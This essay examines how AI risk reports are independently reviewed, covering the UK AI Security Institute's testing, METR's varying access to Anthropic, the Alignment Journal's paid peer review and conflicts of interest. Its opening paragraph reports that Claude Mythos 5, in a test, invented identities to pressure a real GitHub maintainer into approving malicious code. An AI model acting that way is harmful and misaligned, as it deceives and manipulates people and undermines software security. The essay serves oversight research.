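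The UK AI Security Institute tests models directly. Anthropic reported that in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Reviewers who only read the developer's report would have missed this behaviour if the report had left it out, so testing and report review catch different failures.

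### A journal for alignment research

The research that risk reports cite also needs review. The Alignment Journal is open-access and covers work on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. It pays its reviewers, adds a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Authors can submit preprints at any time and in any format.

Reviewers can check some claims in the papers under review more rigorously than others. One paper extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent must contain a model of its environment, detailed enough for someone to approximately reconstruct the environment by questioning the agent. The new proof drops the earlier assumptions that the agent never acts randomly and can see its whole environment. Reviewers can check this proof step by step, but whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real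 language model is less clear-cut. Another paper surveys the weaknesses of more than twenty methods for keeping control of superintelligent AI, including debate, and contains no theorem to check.

Payment may help the journal find reviewers. All four papers on its list needed at least one more reviewer, and two had none. However, a bonus for speed doesn't reward reviewers for finding subtle mistakes, and most reviewers of medical papers missed most of the errors planted in them. The journal could offer a second bonus for serious errors that an editor confirms, but it would then have to discourage reviewers from exaggerating trivial ones.

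### Who can see the evidence, and who controls the text

The terms of METR's reviews varied widely within a single year:

| Review, in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information supplied by Anthropic, plus brief testing | Review and edit, subject to METR's final approval |
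| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Pace of research, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

The review closest to alignment had the narrowest access in the table, and METR spent far more effort on the pace of research. Access was narrow partly because Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

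Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the new arrangement. A METR team gets access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff moved into the company's offices, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The November assessment shows that reviewers may be allowed to state a conclusion but not to show their reasons for it.

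Anthropic says that evaluators should be experts who understand how tests can go wrong, and that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more financially independent than a paid consultant would be. It took no payment for the November assessment, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million from fundraising over six months. But companies give it free use of their models, its team at Anthropic works with the company's equipment, and it needs companies' permission to see anything. METR acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

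Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison fails on that last point because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

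METR's record partly eases the worry about bias. It publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and it questioned another that Anthropic had worded to sound more cautious about the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so its November estimate wasn't simply what it already believed. The objection about authority remains, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't stop a release.

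The Alignment Journal doesn't need a company's permission to publish, so it is more independent in that respect. But its reviewers may know less about the models, since a paper seldom includes everything the researchers saw. The field is also small, and two of the inventors of debate, Christiano and Irving, sit on the journal's advisory board. Even reviewers with no ties to any AI company may share the assumptions of the researchers whose work they review.

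Stated criteria show readers what a reviewer was looking for. In its review of the February risk report, METR assessed the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis, and added recommendations for reducing risk. This let METR reject Anthropic's argument while accepting its conclusion, a distinction that a single overall grade would have hidden. Reviewers still have to use judgement, and two of them could apply the same criteria but disagree about whether a survey of sixteen people is a minor weakness or a fatal one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would at least show whether such disagreements come from the evidence or from the reviewers.

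Published dissent has a similar use. METR states in its reviews where it disagrees with the company, so another expert can take up the argument. The journal's review summaries could do the same for research papers if they preserve unresolved objections, which are what a safety team most needs to know.

Checking the verdicts later is the hardest part. For Opus 4.6, three months of use and further tests supported the conclusion that it couldn't automate research. Future models will show whether the pace of progress holds up, but outsiders can't score the forecasts that METR saw, because Anthropic redacted them. The company could publish them once they are too old to help a competitor. A verdict that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely has no comparable test, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the model is aligned or that it is misaligned and never had a good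 opportunity to cause one.

A developer and a reviewer could test the review itself. After its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game them. With METR's agreement, a developer could plant false statements in a draft risk report and count how many the reviewers found. Running the trial once with the report alone and once with employee-like access would also show how much the extra access helps reviewers find false statements.
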